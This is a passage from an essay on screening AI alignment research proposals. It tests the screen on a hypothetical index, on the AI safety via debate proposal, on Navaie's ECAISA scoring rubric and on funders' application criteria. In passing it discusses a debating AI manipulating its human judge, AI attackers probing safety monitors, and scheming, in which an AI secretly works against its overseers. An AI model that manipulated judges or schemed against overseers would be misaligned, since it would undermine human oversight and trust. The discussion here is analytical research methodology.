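To make this claim falsifiable, the author must also give up the "settling" excuse or set a deadline for it. The author sets a deadline and agrees to predict which of ten models will do worst. The simplest test is to give one model each dilemma twice in the same wording, because language models often vary their answers at random. If the model contradicts itself as often as it does when the wording changes, the index is measuring randomness, and the author should fix that before anyone runs the larger experiment.

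No outsider has checked the proposal, and the chatbot's approval doesn't count. The reviewer suggests that a second group write the tasks. Having experts spend two days trying to break the proposal would be excessive for such a small claim, but a small grant for the experiment might be reasonable. If the author had refused to define the index, the reviewer would have stopped after 15 minutes.

### AI safety via debate

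A screen that rejects the value coherence index could also reject good work, so it needs to be tested on a good proposal too. Suppose a reviewer had received *AI safety via debate* (2018) when it was new. Its claim fits in a sentence: if two AI systems argue opposite sides, a human judge can reward true answers to questions that the judge couldn't answer alone. The threat it addresses is a system that gives convincing false answers. The paper also defines its main terms, so the proposal passes the first two steps.

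An obvious objection in 2018 was that a clever system might manipulate the judge. *AI safety via debate* answers that the debaters make only short statements, so manipulation should take many of them, and the opponent can win by pointing it out. This answer is incomplete, as the paper acknowledges, but it addresses the actual difficulty. A reviewer at the time couldn't have asked about obfuscated arguments, because nobody described them until 2020.

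The proposal also has a theorem with a stated assumption. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the theorem as showing that debate with perfect play can answer any question in PSPACE (the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes), even if the judge can make only quick checks. Outside the theorem, debate depends on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) objects that a debater lies only if it believes its claim is false, so this assumption doesn't cover questions whose answers the debaters don't know either. Critics could make this objection because the assumption was explicit.

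*AI safety via debate* also names a result that would count against the method. If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end of a debate, the method isn't working. Researchers can measure this by asking for the judge's opinion during the debate. So debate passes every step that can stop a proposal, although in 2018 no outsider had checked it.

Outsiders have since tested parts of the debate proposal, with mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges assessed ten scientific and technological discoveries before and after a debate. People became more accurate, but the effects on weaker language models ranged from significant gains to losses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared debate with simpler ways of judging answers in subjects where researchers can verify the truth.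 It reports that debate helps, but it doesn't test the full safety case. *The Oversight Game* cites a 2024 finding that weak models can judge strong ones in some settings, but not when the gap in ability is too large. The larger claim that debate makes AI systems safe would still fail when the reviewer lists its assumptions, because Buhl and colleagues found several that nobody can yet support.

This trial was fairly easy because debate's inventors were established researchers who wrote clearly. Wegener's theory of continental drift is a harder case. A reviewer who recomputed the forces he proposed would have found them far too weak to move continents, and might have stopped there. But a wrong number should disqualify a proposal only if the central claim depends on it, and Wegener's claim that the continents had moved didn't depend on his explanation of what moved them.

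### Navaie's code

The fullest published rubric for alignment research is the Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment (ECAISA), which Navaie proposed in July 2026. For each of its eight principles, a paper gets 0 if the practice is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it meets the standard. When in doubt, the scorer gives the lower mark.

| Principle | What a paper needs for full marks |
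|---|---|
| Transparency | Enough code, data and detail for others to examine the work, or a documented case for withholding some |
| Full reporting | Failures as well as successes, funding and conflicts of interest, and a way to correct errors |
| Proportionate claims | Clear measures and baselines, and at least one test of robustness |
| Independent verification | A check by outsiders, or a release designed for one with a clear protocol |
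| Care of files | Versions, a permanent identifier, a licence and someone responsible for upkeep |
| Red-teaming | A planned attempt to make the system fail, with a threat model and full results |
| Uncertainty | A list of assumptions and unknowns, the remaining risk, and what would prove the claim false |
| Decision relevance | The limits of the claim, and advice on when to rely on it |

The requirements depend on how people will use a claim. An exploratory idea needs clear labels on its conjectures, a short list of uncertainties and a note of any conflicts of interest. A claim a company uses to justify releasing a system should meet all eight principles. A reviewer could also consider the claim's intended use when deciding how long the experts should spend on an attack.

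Authors may learn to satisfy a checklist without doing better research, so Navaie adds seven safeguards:

- random audits of the files that authors say they have released
- outside verification of safety claims chosen by lottery
- digital fingerprints that reveal later changes to files
- a public page for reporting errors
- a public log of what authors withheld and why
- minimum contents for red-team reports
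- disclosure of any special access that outsiders lack

The lottery is probably the strongest of these. If each claim has an independent one in ten chance of being picked, and every hollow claim picked is exposed, a laboratory that makes ten hollow claims has a 65 per cent chance of exposure. The list of uncertainties protects less than Navaie suggests, because a chatbot can write a plausible list in a minute.

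Four of the ten papers in the pilot study reported worst-case or adversarial results. All four were about red-teaming or robustness, where such testing is the topic. The other six, which were about human feedback or models' internal workings, reported no such results.

In a separate audit, Navaie applied the rubric to eight influential papers. A second person scored three of them, which gave 24 pairs of scores. The two coders agreed on 83 per cent, or 20 of the 24. But coders who both give a lot of zeros will often agree by luck, so Navaie also reports Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. The weighted version squares the size of each disagreement, so confusing a 0 with a 2 counts four times as much as confusing a 0 with a 1:

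kappa = 1 − (average squared disagreement) / (average squared disagreement expected by chance)

If all four disagreements were by one point, the average squared disagreement was 4/24, or about 0.17. Chance alone would give about 0.8, so kappa would be 1 − 0.17/0.8 = 0.79, the figure Navaie reports. That usually counts as substantial agreement, but 24 pairs is a small sample. The true rate of exact agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 93 per cent, and even that range is too narrow, because the scores came from only three papers.

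The rubric is itself a proposal with a coined acronym, a small sample and a pilot coded by its author, so we should screen it the same way. The acronym is harmless, since it stands for a list of duties. But once we replace it with those duties, the claim that research under the code is easier to audit becomes almost true by definition, because outsiders can check a paper more easily when they have its data. A more interesting claim would be that such papers are right more often, or that their errors are corrected sooner. Navaie doesn't claim to have shown this, and proposes a test that compares matched papers with and without these practices.

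One principle fails the substitution test. In the list of duties, the eighth principle is "epistemic hygiene", which includes labelling conjecture and appointing devil's advocates. In the scoring table, it is "decision relevance", which covers the limits of a claim and how to act on it. A paper could satisfy either without the other, so a reviewer using the list and a reviewer using the table would score different things.

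Recomputing the main numbers reveals another mistake. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but the audit's averages for the four groups are 0.75, 0, 1 and 1. The average across all eight papers is about 0.63, and only two principles scored higher. The principles that scored zero throughout were full reporting and uncertainty. However, a paper can score 1 for strong checks by its own team, so it's possible that no outsider verified any of the eight papers.

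Navaie could correct these ordinary errors in an afternoon. Navaie also acknowledges that the samples are small, that the coding was done in-house, and that the code isn't yet a validated intervention. The code therefore passes the screen as a proposal for a scoring system, but journals shouldn't make it compulsory until outsiders have tried it on many more papers.

The rubric is best at judging whether a paper documents its work well. A worthless index could get full marks for transparency and care of files, and a correct theorem could get 0 for red-teaming even though red-teaming may be irrelevant to it. The seven steps are better at finding a bad argument, but a reviewer who used only those steps might never ask whether the paper left out failed experiments. When checking the assumptions of an experimental paper, a reviewer could sensibly add Navaie's questions about full reporting.

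### What funders ask

Funders usually judge plans, so they can't expect results. The Alignment Project, a grant programme led by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), asked applicants for a problem statement of up to 500 words. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for the first stage: whether the proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their proposals with a research sponsor, and a panel that didn't include the sponsors assessed the revised proposals.

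The programme received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The timetable allowed one week for the first stage, or about 160 applications per working day, so most of the selection happened quickly.

Like the first steps of the screen, AISI's criteria called for a well-defined problem and clear objectives. But they did not require applicants to say what result would show that the idea is wrong, as DARPA's final exam does. Applicants also had to belong to an organisation and list up to five relevant research outputs from the team. These requirements are reasonable for a funder that has to trust people with up to £1 million, but they are a poor way to judge an idea. Yitang Zhang, who proved the result on gaps between primes, had a university post but very few papers to list.

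Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) first asked applicants for only 300 words and aimed to reply within two weeks. It told some applicants to revise and resubmit. Anyone proposing an entirely new plan for aligning superintelligent systems had to explain how it would avoid or reduce scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its overseers. Including this known objection in the application form lets authors who have never heard of the problem learn about it before writing a full proposal.

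Funders could also pay for the outside checks that most papers lack. Navaie suggests spending 5 to 10 per cent of their safety budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims. For the Alignment Project's £27 million, that would be about £1.4 million to £2.7 million.

### Where the different views would change the order

People who trust an experienced reader's judgment would probably start with the substitution test and restate the claim afterwards, which would hardly change the time needed. Followers of Popper would ask what result would refute the claim before checking its assumptions, because there is little point in examining a claim that no result could refute. In the example with 300 proposals, this order would save about an hour if each step rejected the same share as before. The substitution test would still have to come first, however, because nobody can name a refuting result until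 the terms are defined.

Security researchers would attack a proposal earlier in the screening whenever doing so takes little effort. If the proposal is a working monitor, they can run AI attackers against it overnight and read the results before they read the paper. They would also ask early what systems the author has broken. The answer helps decide whose proposal to attack first, but a newcomer with a good idea may not have broken any.

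Reviewers who accept only machine-checked proof would first run the proof checker on any formal proof the author has supplied, since this takes little of their time. They would then spend most of their effort on the definitions. If the author has supplied no formal proof, they would ask for a formal statement of the claim, which would stop nearly all current alignment proposals, including most of the useful ones.

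Critics of screening would let authors reply before any rejection became final. They would also send a few rejected proposals to the experts, especially those the reviewer found hard to understand. If there were enough reviewers, these critics would stop screening after the substitution test and give a full review to every proposal that passed it. In the example, that means 140 proposals and 280 days of work.
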